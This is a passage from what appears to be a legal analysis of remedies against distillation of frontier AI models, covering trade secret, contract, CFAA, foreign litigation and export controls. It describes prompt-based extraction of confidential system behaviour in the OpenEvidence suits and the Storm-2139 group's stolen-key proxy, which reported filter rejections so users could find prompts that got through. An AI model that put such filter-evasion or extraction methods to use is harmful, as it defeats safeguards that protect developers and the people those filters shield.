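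The developer's first difficulty is identifying the secret. Sokhansanj doubts that ordinary answers qualify, because anyone with an account can get them. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, a newsletter article for software developers, treats the model's learned behaviour, encoded in its parameters, as the secret. On this view, the answers are only the means of extracting it.

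The distiller will reply that it was reverse engineering, which means starting from a product and working out how it was made. The Supreme Court called this a fair and honest method in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), and under the Act it isn't improper. For example, a manufacturer may buy a competitor's coffee machine, take it apart and copy the mechanism.

Legal Layer argues that a knowing breach of the terms defeats this defence. Someone who buys a coffee machine owns it outright, but an API customer gets access on conditions, including not building a competing model. The article relies on *ProCD* and *Bowers* to show that a contract can take away the freedom to study a product. It adds that the Act counts breach of a duty to maintain secrecy as an improper way to get information.

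This argument has two problems. First, *ProCD* and *Bowers* show only that a court may enforce such a promise as a contract, not that it would treat the breach as theft of a secret. Second, a customer who promises not to train a competing model may still publish the answers, so the customer hasn't promised to keep anything secret. Legal Layer accepts that a court might allow only the contract claim if the distiller had honest access.

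The argument is much stronger against a distiller that lied to get access. The Act lists misrepresentation among the improper means, and opening an account under a false identity fits that term well. Jyh-An Lee, in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation*, also says that the legal stakes depend on how the distiller got access and what limits applied to that access. But the developer would still need a secret, and lying to obtain information that is available to everyone doesn't make that information secret.

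The closest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a competitor used automated software to collect tens of millions of quotes from a public life insurance website. Anyone could get a single quote for free, but the Eleventh Circuit allowed the claim to proceed in 2020 because someone who took enough quotes could reconstruct the valuable database behind them, which no person could have done by hand. The defendants eventually lost, and the court upheld the result in 2024.

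The case clearly resembles the 16 million exchanges with Claude, but Compulife's competitor was rebuilding a database entry by entry, while a distiller trains a different model to behave similarly. Sokhansanj adds that the case also involved alleged copying of software code, and thinks it marks the outer limit of trade secret law. Legal Layer is more optimistic about developers' chances but calls the extension to distillation untested.

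The developers' best candidate for a trade secret is probably the hidden reasoning of models such as Claude, which is valuable for training and which developers keep from customers. If Anthropic could prove its allegation that Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered this reasoning, it could identify a specific secret and the trick used to obtain it. The defence would presumably argue that Claude output the reasoning when prompted, so Anthropic can't claim to have guarded it.

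### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

OpenEvidence, a smaller company whose AI system answers doctors' questions, has already sued over tricks of this kind. It sued three rivals in 2025, starting in February with Pathway Medical, a Canadian company. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had used stolen credentials and malicious prompts to extract trade secrets and build a "copycat" product. The complaint included claims for trade secret misappropriation, breach of contract and unfair competition, as well as claims under the CFAA and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

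According to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), OpenEvidence accused Pathway in its complaint of impersonating a medical provider in Florida and sending dozens of prompts designed to make OpenEvidence's system reveal how it worked. Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that OpenEvidence hadn't identified any trade secret and that the CFAA doesn't apply to public websites. Mayer Brown's *Trade Secrets Emerge as Path for Cos. to Protect AI Works* uses the case to illustrate that AI products have a general weakness because they exist to respond to requests, which people can exploit to get confidential information.

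The court never had to decide, because OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit in October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reported that this followed the purchase of Pathway by Doximity, another defendant. OpenEvidence kept the right to sue again and planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity.

OpenEvidence settled its suit accusing Veracity Health of breaking OpenEvidence's terms of service to get information from the product. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) says the parties told a California court about the settlement on 31 October, without making the settlement terms public. This is probably the settled jailbreaking case that Sokhansanj mentions without naming, and whose trade secret claim observers considered highly questionable.

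The remaining case was still active in November 2025. Doximity had asked the judge to dismiss it, saying OpenEvidence was using the courts to "stifle fair competition", according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*.

A settlement creates no precedent, so a frontier developer can't tell from these suits whether it would win. But they show that a company can plead almost every available claim at once and get at least one rival to settle. OpenEvidence could also name the rivals it accused, while a developer doesn't always know who is behind a distillation campaign.

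### When does breaking the terms become hacking?

The CFAA, the main US computer crime law, covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. Victims can also sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. Website owners used to argue that anyone who broke their terms had exceeded authorised access, and for years many courts agreed.

The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. His job gave him access to the database, but his department's rules forbade using it for private purposes. The court decided that he hadn't exceeded his access, because the law concerns which parts of a computer someone may enter, whatever their motive. The judges worried that the broader reading would turn ordinary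 breaches of website terms into crimes.

A customer who pays for an API account and trains a rival model on the answers is in much the same position as Van Buren. The customer had permission to receive the answers, so using them for a forbidden purpose may be a breach of contract but isn't hacking.

A person who gets round a ban is in a different position, because the developer has withdrawn permission to enter at all. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which the Second Circuit upheld convictions of people who had entered other people's details to get past the identity check on a public state website, and then extracted protected records. A distiller who uses another firm's API key is doing something very similar.

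The law is less clear on new accounts opened under invented names. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company broke the CFAA when it switched internet addresses to keep using Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its original ones. The ruling helps developers, but it predates *Van Buren* and depended on a direct warning to the company. A developer whose automated system closes 5,000 accounts under false names may never have warned the laboratory behind them. Once it has identified the laboratory, the developer could strengthen a later case simply by writing to withdraw permission.

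Regional restrictions raise a question the Supreme Court left open: whether a written rule can make access unauthorised, or only a technical barrier can. Unlike a ban on training, which restricts what a customer does with the answers, a ban on Chinese-owned companies restricts who may use the service at all. Anthropic could therefore argue that such a company never had authorisation. This would be a risky test case because the court firmly resisted turning website terms into criminal law.

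Henderson and Lemley also doubt that using clever prompts counts as hacking. Someone who gets a model to answer a question it normally refuses has used the same text box as everyone else, without bypassing a password. Recovering encrypted reasoning may be closer to entering a restricted area, but courts have not tested that either.

An older claim, trespass to chattels, protects physical property such as computers. In California, the owner has to show harm to the machines. The judge in *X Corp.* later let X pursue an amended version of this claim because it alleged that automated collection had caused server failures. A developer would need similar evidence, which may be hard to get when a distillation campaign is designed to look like ordinary traffic.

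### Do the developers contradict themselves?

AI developers train their models on other people's books, articles and websites, and tell courts that this is fair use. Yet their terms forbid customers to train rival models on the outputs. Henderson and Lemley see "a certain hypocrisy" in this.

The two positions are legally compatible. Fair use is a defence against a copyright infringement claim, so it doesn't directly apply when a developer sues over a broken promise. Similarly, a critic who can lawfully quote from a novel could still promise the publisher not to. Judges sometimes refuse to grant an order to a claimant who has behaved badly, but the misconduct normally has to concern the same dispute, and OpenAI's treatment of a newspaper has little to do with whether a laboratory kept its promise to OpenAI.

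The charge does gain legal force through preemption. A court that follows *X Corp.* will ask whether the terms take away a freedom that copyright law gives the public, and a developer that itself relies on that freedom will struggle to explain why its customers shouldn't have it.

It also makes suing riskier. Many websites now have their own terms against AI training, and a developer that won a ruling in favour of such terms might soon see it cited against itself. AI companies already face related claims. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, which tracks these cases, lists a June 2025 suit by three authors against OpenAI and Microsoft that alleges breach of contract as well as copyright infringement. Sony Music and Warner Chappell accuse Anthropic of taking song lyrics by scraping websites, among other methods, according to Law360's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over 'Brazen' IP Theft*. Henderson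 and Lemley suspect that similar worries explain why Google hadn't sued the companies reported to have scraped YouTube.

Developers can partly answer the moral charge by arguing that learning from a novel to build a general assistant doesn't replace the novel, whereas a distilled model is meant to replace the original. Courts have given this distinction some weight. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a Delaware judge ruled in 2025 that a company couldn't use Westlaw's summaries of legal cases to train a competing search tool. The Third Circuit agreed in September 2026 that this wasn't fair use, but distinguished the tool from generative AI (The Rio Times, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). Two California judges found in favour of AI companies in June 2025, though one of them warned that such copying would often be illegal.

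The comparison is limited, because people wrote Westlaw's summaries and Thomson Reuters could claim copyright in them. The charge of inconsistency is therefore mostly moral, but it has enough legal force to make a developer hesitate to sue.

### The same clause in Europe and China

EU law may be more favorable to developers, at least on contracts. Its Trade Secrets Directive allows reverse engineering but, as Legal Layer explains, lets a contract forbid it. The lack of copyright in a model's answers, which causes developers so much trouble in the United States, could help them in the EU. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), a Dutch company had taken flight data from Ryanair's website, whose terms forbade this. The EU's highest court ruled that if neither copyright nor the EU's special right in databases protected the data, the users' freedoms under the EU's database law wouldn't apply either,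 so Ryanair could restrict use by contract, subject to national law. Irish law governs Anthropic's European business contracts, and a court applying it would have to take that ruling into account.

Legal Layer also discusses the EU's exception for text and data mining, which allows commercial training on works that the trainer can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has opted out in a machine-readable form. The exception is less relevant to distillation when the model's output has no copyright, because copying that text requires no exception. Where the exception does apply, it doesn't cover anyone who gained access with fraudulent credentials.

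Chinese law would treat the clause as a standard term. Under the Civil Code, a company that supplies such terms must reasonably draw the customer's attention to any that are of major concern to the customer, and a court can void a term that unreasonably restricts the customer's main rights. A laboratory would probably argue both points. The Supreme People's Court's 2020 rules on trade secrets also accept reverse engineering, but not as a defense for someone who first got the secret improperly.

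China's amended Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, looks more promising for a developer. It forbids a business to use fraud or evade technical controls to obtain and use data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms the other business and disrupts competition. Using fake accounts seems to qualify as fraud or evasion, and the developer wouldn't have to prove that it owned the model's answers or had kept them secret. But it would have to persuade a Chinese court that the answers count as data it holds, and that it has suffered unfair competition in China even though it refuses to serve that market.

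## Could a lawsuit reach a defendant abroad?

A developer with a good claim still has to identify the user, show that a court has power over them, deliver the court papers, gather evidence, win, and collect. Microsoft has tried the first few steps against a group that stole access to AI models, and its case shows how much a court can do without getting hold of any defendant.

### Microsoft and Storm-2139

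In July 2024, Microsoft's staff noticed that somebody was using a customer's API key, the secret code that identifies a paying account, to make sexualised images of celebrities. The key gave access to Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. Staff cancelled the key, but Microsoft later said that more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board. Customers had left those keys exposed on a public platform.

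According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the group, which the company calls Storm-2139, had built a program named de3u and software for a proxy server. Users typed a request into de3u, which sent it to the proxy server. The server forwarded the request to Microsoft's computers using a stolen key and saved the finished picture on an Amazon computer in Virginia. De3u also told users when Microsoft's filters had rejected a prompt, so they could work out by trial and error what would get through. The group resold this access.

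Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. The court issued a temporary restraining order and an injunction that let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that after the court unsealed the filings in January, members of the group speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, and some people posted the personal details of Microsoft's lawyers online. Others, including several suspected members, emailed the lawyers to blame someone else.

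By late February, Microsoft had named four defendants, who it said were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. It believed others were in Austria, Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark.

Microsoft brought federal claims under the CFAA, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, trademark law and RICO, a statute against organised crime. It also brought claims under Virginia law for trespass to chattels and interference with contracts. It did not sue for breach of contract, although it said repeatedly that the group had violated its terms. The defendants had used other people's keys to get access, so Microsoft would presumably have struggled to show that they had agreed to those terms. In a 2026 case, Microsoft did claim breach of contract. Two of the defendants in that case had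 allegedly opened more than 580 fraudulent Microsoft accounts themselves, according to the law blog Internet Cases.

The Storm-2139 suit has no reported final outcome. In *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of cases that runs to June 2026, Microsoft credits the suit with seizing the group's domains and cutting off its revenue, but reports no judgment, damages or arrest. The suit was still useful because the service stopped working for customers everywhere. Microsoft achieved this by acting against web addresses that American companies administer, which is much easier than acting against a defendant in Iran.

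Other cases on the list went further because another country's authorities took over. Microsoft won an order against a phishing group in November 2024, and in February 2026 an Egyptian court sentenced members of the group to two to three years in prison. A US civil suit can evidently help put a foreign defendant in prison, but only if the authorities in the defendant's own country want to prosecute.

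### A court with power over the defendant

A US court needs personal jurisdiction over a defendant, which usually means a connection between the defendant, the place and the dispute. Harm to an American company isn't enough by itself. Microsoft pointed to the Amazon computer in Virginia and to the group's .org and .net web addresses, whose registries are in the same state. Using a .org address seems a weak basis for being sued in Virginia, so Microsoft also relied on federal Rule 4(k)(2). If no single state's courts have jurisdiction over a foreign defendant, the rule lets a federal court consider the defendant's connections with the United States as a whole. It applies only to claims under federal law, so a developer suing only for breach of contract couldn't use it.

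Contracts can solve this problem in advance. In a forum clause, the customer agrees that particular courts may hear any dispute. A governing-law clause settles only which law applies, not which court hears the case, since a court in Singapore can apply California law. An arbitration clause sends the dispute to a private arbitrator, whose decision is called an award. Developers can combine these clauses. The consumer terms OpenAI published in November 2023 sent most disputes to arbitration but let either side ask a court for an order to stop abuse of the service.

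All of this depends on the defendant having agreed to the terms. An engineer who opened an account under a false name can deny having opened it, and the developer must then prove otherwise before it can rely on its forum clause. If a reseller opened the account and a paid recruit passed the identity check, the defendant laboratory can also argue that neither was acting on its behalf. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* identifies this as a practical weakness of contract claims, since a developer must show who acted, under which account and with what intent.

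Without an agreement, the developer must rely on the defendant's other connections with the United States. These can be enough to give a US court jurisdiction, even over a company in Shanghai. In September 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued MiniMax, one of the laboratories accused of distillation, over its image and video generator, Hailuo. MiniMax argued that the court had no jurisdiction over the Chinese company, according to MLex's *MiniMax, Nanonoble move to dismiss studios' US copyright case* (2026). The judge disagreed in May 2026 and let the copyright claims proceed against both the Shanghai company and its Singapore co-defendant, as Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) explains. The ruling helps developers but does not settle whether a court would have jurisdiction in a distillation case, which would concern requests sent to a developer's servers rather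 than a product for the public.

### Delivering the papers

A defendant must also receive formal notice of the case. Under the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on sending court papers abroad, each member country has a central authority that receives foreign papers and arranges delivery. China requires this route and does not allow delivery by post. Specialists working for the film studios told them that service in China and Singapore could take eight to 24 months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*. By then, the judge had threatened to dismiss the case because 90 days had passed.

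The studios avoided the wait because MiniMax's American lawyers offered to accept the papers, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Disney v. Minimax case marches on as Disney served Quinn Emanuel attorneys* (2026). A company that plans to defend itself gains little by avoiding service, but a small reseller with nothing in the United States doesn't have that reason to cooperate.

Email would be much faster, but the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, has ruled that the Convention forbids serving defendants in mainland China by email. Morrison Foerster's *Second Circuit Holds That the Hague Service Convention Prohibits Email Service* describes the dispute, which concerned counterfeit Baby Shark products. The Convention doesn't apply when the defendant's address is unknown, so a developer may be able to serve an anonymous reseller by email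 while it waits a year or more to serve a laboratory with a well-known head office.

Courts have been less strict about how defendants in some other countries are served. Microsoft sued three people it accused of running Storm-1152, a Vietnam-based business that had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *[Proposed] Order for Default Judgment and Permanent Injunction* treats email as adequate service on them. Sellers like these most closely resemble the people who supply accounts to proxy resellers. Microsoft says that seizing their infrastructure cut fraudulent sign-ups by about 60 per cent, a larger effect than most judgments against absent defendants have.

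### Evidence on the other side

A developer would want a laboratory's training records to show what the laboratory did with a model's answers. China's Data Security Law requires companies to get government approval before giving a foreign court data stored in China. Such laws don't automatically stop US judges from ordering disclosure. In *Richmark v. Timber Falling Consultants* (1992), a Chinese company refused to hand over information, claiming it was a state secret, and the Ninth Circuit upheld both the order to produce it and the fines for refusing.

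A defendant may choose to lose a case rather than hand over evidence. Google sued two men it accused of running a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, from Russia. They ignored the suit at first, then appeared and disputed service and jurisdiction. They lost by default after failing to cooperate with requests for evidence, according to SDNY Blog's *Judge Cote Grants Google Permanent Injunction Against Botnet Operators*. A Chinese laboratory could make the same choice. The developer would then win without seeing the training records, and nobody would learn how much distillation had contributed to the model.

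### Judgment or award

No treaty obliges China, Russia or Iran to enforce a US court's judgment. Chinese courts can do so on the basis of reciprocity, which means treating American judgments as American courts treat Chinese ones. A court in Wuhan enforced a California judgment in 2017, and a court in Shanghai enforced an Illinois judgment in 2018. In early 2022, China's Supreme People's Court published guidance that made reciprocity easier to show. But the guidance doesn't cover judgments on intellectual property or unfair competition, and it lets courts refuse damages that greatly exceed the actual loss.

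A Chinese court will also check that the defendant received proper notice under the relevant treaty, so a developer that persuades an American judge to allow service by email may win quickly but be unable to collect in China. Its best chance of collecting would be a plain contract judgment for a provable sum, obtained after serving the defendant as the treaty requires, which is slow. But contract claims based on usage terms are uncertain in American courts.

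Enforcement can also fail in friendly countries. English courts generally won't enforce a US default judgment against someone who was never in the United States and never accepted its courts' authority. If Microsoft won by default against the British defendant in the Storm-2139 case, it might have to bring a new case in London. A forum clause helps here because agreeing to a court in advance counts as accepting its authority.

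Arbitration avoids much of this difficulty. More than 170 countries, including China, Russia and Iran, have joined the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty that requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitral awards. Courts may refuse only on limited grounds, such as the lack of a valid agreement, inadequate notice or a conflict with public policy. A simple mistake of law by the arbitrator is not a ground for refusal. In China, a lower court needs approval from higher courts to refuse enforcement.

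Arbitration can also remove the problem of serving a defendant abroad. In *Rockefeller v. SinoType* (2020), a Chinese company had agreed to arbitrate in California and to receive notices by courier. It didn't take part in the arbitration, and the arbitrator awarded the other side about $414 million. The California Supreme Court held that the company had waived formal service by agreeing to notice by courier, so the Hague Convention did not apply.

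That contract was between two businesses that knew each other's names. A laboratory that distilled a model through a false account, however, can invoke the first ground for refusal in the New York Convention and tell a Chinese court that it never agreed to arbitrate. The court can examine that question for itself, and the laboratory may well be right if it bought the model's answers from a reseller.

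| Step | China | Russia | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving US court papers | Through a central authority, often slowly | In the Hague Convention, but has refused US requests since 2003 | Outside the Convention |
| Getting evidence | Needs government approval | Almost no cooperation | Almost no cooperation |
| Enforcing a US judgment | Possible, through reciprocity | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
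| Enforcing an award | Required, with exceptions | Required, but sanctioned Russians can take disputes to Russian courts | Required, but US sanctions complicate payment |

Foreign spies are even harder to sue. A foreign government is generally immune from suit in the United States, and one federal appeals court has held that this immunity covers hacking directed from abroad. So a developer probably couldn't successfully sue the Russian state hackers described earlier, even if it knew their names and addresses.

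### WhatsApp v. NSO Group

The difficulty of collecting a judgment matters less if the defendant can't safely ignore an American court. NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells Pegasus, a program that governments use to spy on phones. WhatsApp sued NSO in California in October 2019, alleging that it had sent malware to about 1,400 devices. The claims included computer hacking and breach of WhatsApp's terms of service, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

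NSO unsuccessfully argued that it shared the immunity of its government customers. It then argued that its code and other evidence were state secrets that it couldn't legally produce in the United States. Davis Polk, the law firm that represented WhatsApp, says it overcame that objection by relying on *Richmark*. NSO still withheld part of the code, and the court penalised the company, as Courthouse News reported. In December 2024 the judge found NSO liable.

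In May 2025 the jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages, according to JURIST's *US jury orders NSO Group to pay WhatsApp $168M in damages*. The punitive damages were 376 times the compensation. In October the judge cut them to $4 million, about nine times the compensation, and permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users (CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*). NSO has appealed against the finding of liability, the damages and the injunction.

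After six years of litigation, WhatsApp had an award of less than $4.5 million, which may not have covered its legal fees. The injunction mattered far more, as NSO had argued that such an order could "force it out of business" (SecurityWeek, 2025). The threat was credible because NSO wanted a future in the American market, and it confirmed that same month that American investors had bought control of it. NSO also sent witnesses to testify in California, as EPIC's *When Courts Reach the Merits, Spyware Loses* notes.

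An AI developer in the same position should probably care less about damages than about an order barring a laboratory from selling the distilled model to Americans. The developer would need to choose its defendant carefully, since NSO fought the case for six years and had strong reasons to appear in court.

### Which of the accused companies could ignore a US court?

Alibaba probably could not ignore an American court. Its shares trade in New York, it runs data centres in the United States, and AWS offers its Qwen models to customers. In 2024 it agreed to pay $433.5 million to settle a shareholder suit in New York, which suggests it doesn't think it is beyond the reach of American courts. A listing doesn't by itself give a court jurisdiction over an unrelated dispute, and Alibaba is a group of separate companies, so the one that trained Qwen may own nothing in America. But a developer that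 obtained a judgment against the right company in the group would have a realistic chance of being paid.

MiniMax is less exposed, though more than one might expect of a company based in Shanghai. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and has reported earning most of its revenue outside mainland China. Courts in Hong Kong and Singapore can enforce a foreign money judgment without a treaty if the defendant accepted the foreign court's authority, much as English courts do. MiniMax has also already hired American lawyers to defend its video business in the studios' California case, and it would probably do the same to protect its language models.

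DeepSeek has much less to lose. It is privately owned, with no US listing and no substantial American assets that are publicly known. A US court could order it to stop offering its app and API to Americans, but American companies already run their own copies of its open-weight models. An injunction binds the defendant and those who knowingly act together with it. A cloud company that downloaded the model on its own initiative might well fall outside that group, so the developer suing DeepSeek would have to bring separate claims against American businesses that had never promised it anything.

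This makes a lawsuit most useful against companies with a large international business. Those companies may also be the easiest to deter with a lawyer's letter, but they have the money to contest every step. Resellers and lone hackers, by contrast, have nothing in the United States except perhaps a web address. A private plaintiff can do little to them beyond seizing that address, which is one reason developers look to governments for sanctions.

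### Suing in China

A developer could avoid the problem of enforcement by suing where the defendant is. A Chinese court can serve a Hangzhou company within days and freeze its bank account. Chinese judges have also protected data and AI models from competitors.

The closest precedent on usage terms is *Weibo v. Maimai*, which a Beijing court decided in 2016. Maimai, a professional networking app, had an agreement to use Weibo's API but took more user data than the agreement allowed. The court treated this as unfair competition and awarded Weibo 2 million yuan. It didn't require Weibo to own the data the way a copyright holder owns a book.

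Chinese courts have since extended similar protection to a model itself. Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app, had trained a model that turns a user's picture into a comic-book character. It sued the company behind a rival camera app, whose model had nearly the same structure and parameters. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a ruling for Douyin in 2025, holding that Douyin's investment in the model gave it a legally protected competitive interest. Damages were about 1.6 million yuan, a very small sum for a large laboratory.

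Distillation differs from that case because Douyin could compare two sets of parameters, while a distilled model has its own parameters and may have a completely different structure. A developer would instead have to base its claim on the fake accounts and the millions of answers, under the ban on obtaining data by fraud that China added to its unfair competition law in 2025.

The developer would also have to explain in court how it traced those accounts, and the laboratory's engineers would read the evidence. A Chinese defendant might also object that the developer's own terms send disputes to San Francisco or to an arbitrator. The judges would have to decide whether a leading Chinese laboratory had cheated an American company that refuses to serve China, after their own government had publicly called such accusations baseless. Foreign companies do win cases in Chinese courts, but few would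 choose this as their first case there.

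## What can export controls and sanctions do that contracts cannot?

A developer that sues abroad needs a court with power over the defendant. The US government can avoid that problem by giving orders to the defendant's suppliers. If it forbids American companies to sell a laboratory chips or handle its payments, the ban works even if the laboratory never accepts any terms or appears in court. Export controls and financial sanctions both work this way, but they cover different things, and export controls have a large gap for AI services.

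### Licences, lists and frozen accounts

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main system of export controls, which covers goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use something. Sending a controlled item out of the United States is an export, and sending it on from one foreign country to another is a re-export. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, known as a "deemed export" because the law treats it as a shipment to the person's home country.

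Whether an export needs a licence can depend on the item, the destination, the use or the recipient. An advanced AI chip needs a licence to go to China whoever the buyer is. A basic office computer usually doesn't, unless the buyer is on the Entity List. BIS can also tell a single company in writing that a particular export now needs a licence.

A committee of officials from several departments decides whom to put on the Entity List. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* explains that the committee needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company is acting, or may act, against US national security or foreign policy interests. It doesn't have to show that the company broke a law or a contract. Suppliers then need a licence to provide the company with any item the listing covers, and BIS often presumes that it will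 refuse.

The government needs sanctions to freeze money or forbid ordinary services, because a listing does neither. It usually imposes them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The President declares a national emergency over a foreign threat, and the Treasury can then name people and companies connected with the threat. American banks must freeze their property, and Americans may not trade with them or provide services to them. The freeze automatically extends to companies in which the named parties own a stake of at least 50 percent.

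A firm in Texas needs a licence to send a controlled server to a laboratory on the Entity List, but it may do the laboratory's bookkeeping without one. If the Treasury has blocked the laboratory, the firm may not send the server or do the bookkeeping.

### Does selling API access need a licence?

As of early December 2026, an American developer ordinarily needs no export licence merely to let a foreign customer use a closed model through an API. The official position comes from opinions that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote for older kinds of cloud computing. BIS (2009) told one company that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, because the seller wasn't sending the customer any goods, software or technology. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to finished software. If a foreign customer sends data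 to a program on an American server and gets the result back, "there is no export of software".

The opinions leave some exceptions. A provider needs a licence if it knows its service will directly assist certain work on missiles or on chemical or biological weapons. The 2014 opinion adds that technology might still cross the border in such an arrangement, which could matter if a model's answer contained controlled technical information. The 2009 opinion also warns that Treasury sanctions may require separate permission.

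Outside those cases, the provider doesn't have to ask a customer's nationality. Anthropic's contract is much stricter, since it excludes a Singapore company if its parent is Chinese.

### The June 2026 order

For 18 days in June 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. The order, issued on 12 June, covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreigners from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone.

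Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes both halves of the order as new. Commerce had never classed an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and it had consistently said that remote access was not an export. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but it applied to foreigners worldwide. An American company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

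Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it unconvincing to argue, as Commerce could, that distillation makes access to a model equivalent to handing it over. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs, even though programmers can, with much effort, reconstruct something like the source code from them. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't turn a program into controlled technology, it is hard to see why distillation should do so for a model.

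The essay discusses a narrower theory from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, that an individual answer could count as technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. This theory seems sounder, but it would cover only particular answers, such as some about missile guidance, and wouldn't justify closing a whole model to every foreigner.

Commerce exempted some "trusted partners" from the Mythos requirement on 26 June and withdrew the whole order on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that neither model needed a licence any longer. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement, and no court had ruled on whether it was lawful. The head of BIS later told a House committee that no other department had reviewed the letter and that none needed to,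 according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce can therefore send a letter at any time forbidding a developer to sell API access without a licence.

### Weights, identity checks and rented chips

The government has tried several rules that come closer to AI services. In January 2025, under the outgoing Biden administration, BIS announced controls on the weights (the parameters) of the most powerful closed models. The threshold was 10²⁶ calculations in training, and open-weight models and smaller closed ones were exempt, according to the American law firm King & Spalding. Exporters wouldn't have to comply with most of the changes until 15 May, according to another firm, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. On 13 May the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule, and BIS formally removed it in November 2026.

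That control would have made it illegal to send a closed model's parameters to a Chinese laboratory without a licence. It would have done little to prevent distillation, because API customers never receive the parameters.

Identity checks would have been more relevant. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report any that trained large AI models that could be used for malicious hacking. No final rule appears to have followed. The proposed rule would have covered companies that rent out computers on which customers can run software they choose, but probably not a developer that only lets customers send requests to its own model.

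A Chinese laboratory that couldn't import advanced chips had been able to rent them in Malaysia, for example, because the 2009 opinion treated computing capacity as a service. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, closes much of that gap by controlling the chips in the data centre.

A chip supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's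 H100 chip scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, which have the same score, so its cluster would have been about 2.7 times the threshold.

The limit applies to one data centre or to several linked to work as a unit. It also covers chips already abroad. If the owner of a data centre in Johor bought chips to serve local banks and later offers them to a laboratory in Beijing, the owner needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. BIS will judge applications case by case.

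The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests videos or products. A large Chinese shopping company can keep using overseas chips for its recommendations, but could train a large language model on them only in a data centre that has a licence. A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts American-owned buyers if the sender reports the transaction.

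The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2026 that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas Nvidia chips. Moonshot has reasons both to exaggerate the damage and to play it down, and the rule doesn't cut off all access. Even so, nobody has reported a comparable fear about losing Claude accounts.

The rule doesn't settle whether ordinary API access could count as an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule considerably narrows the old position on cloud services but doesn't entirely overturn it.

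### Threats, and one earlier listing

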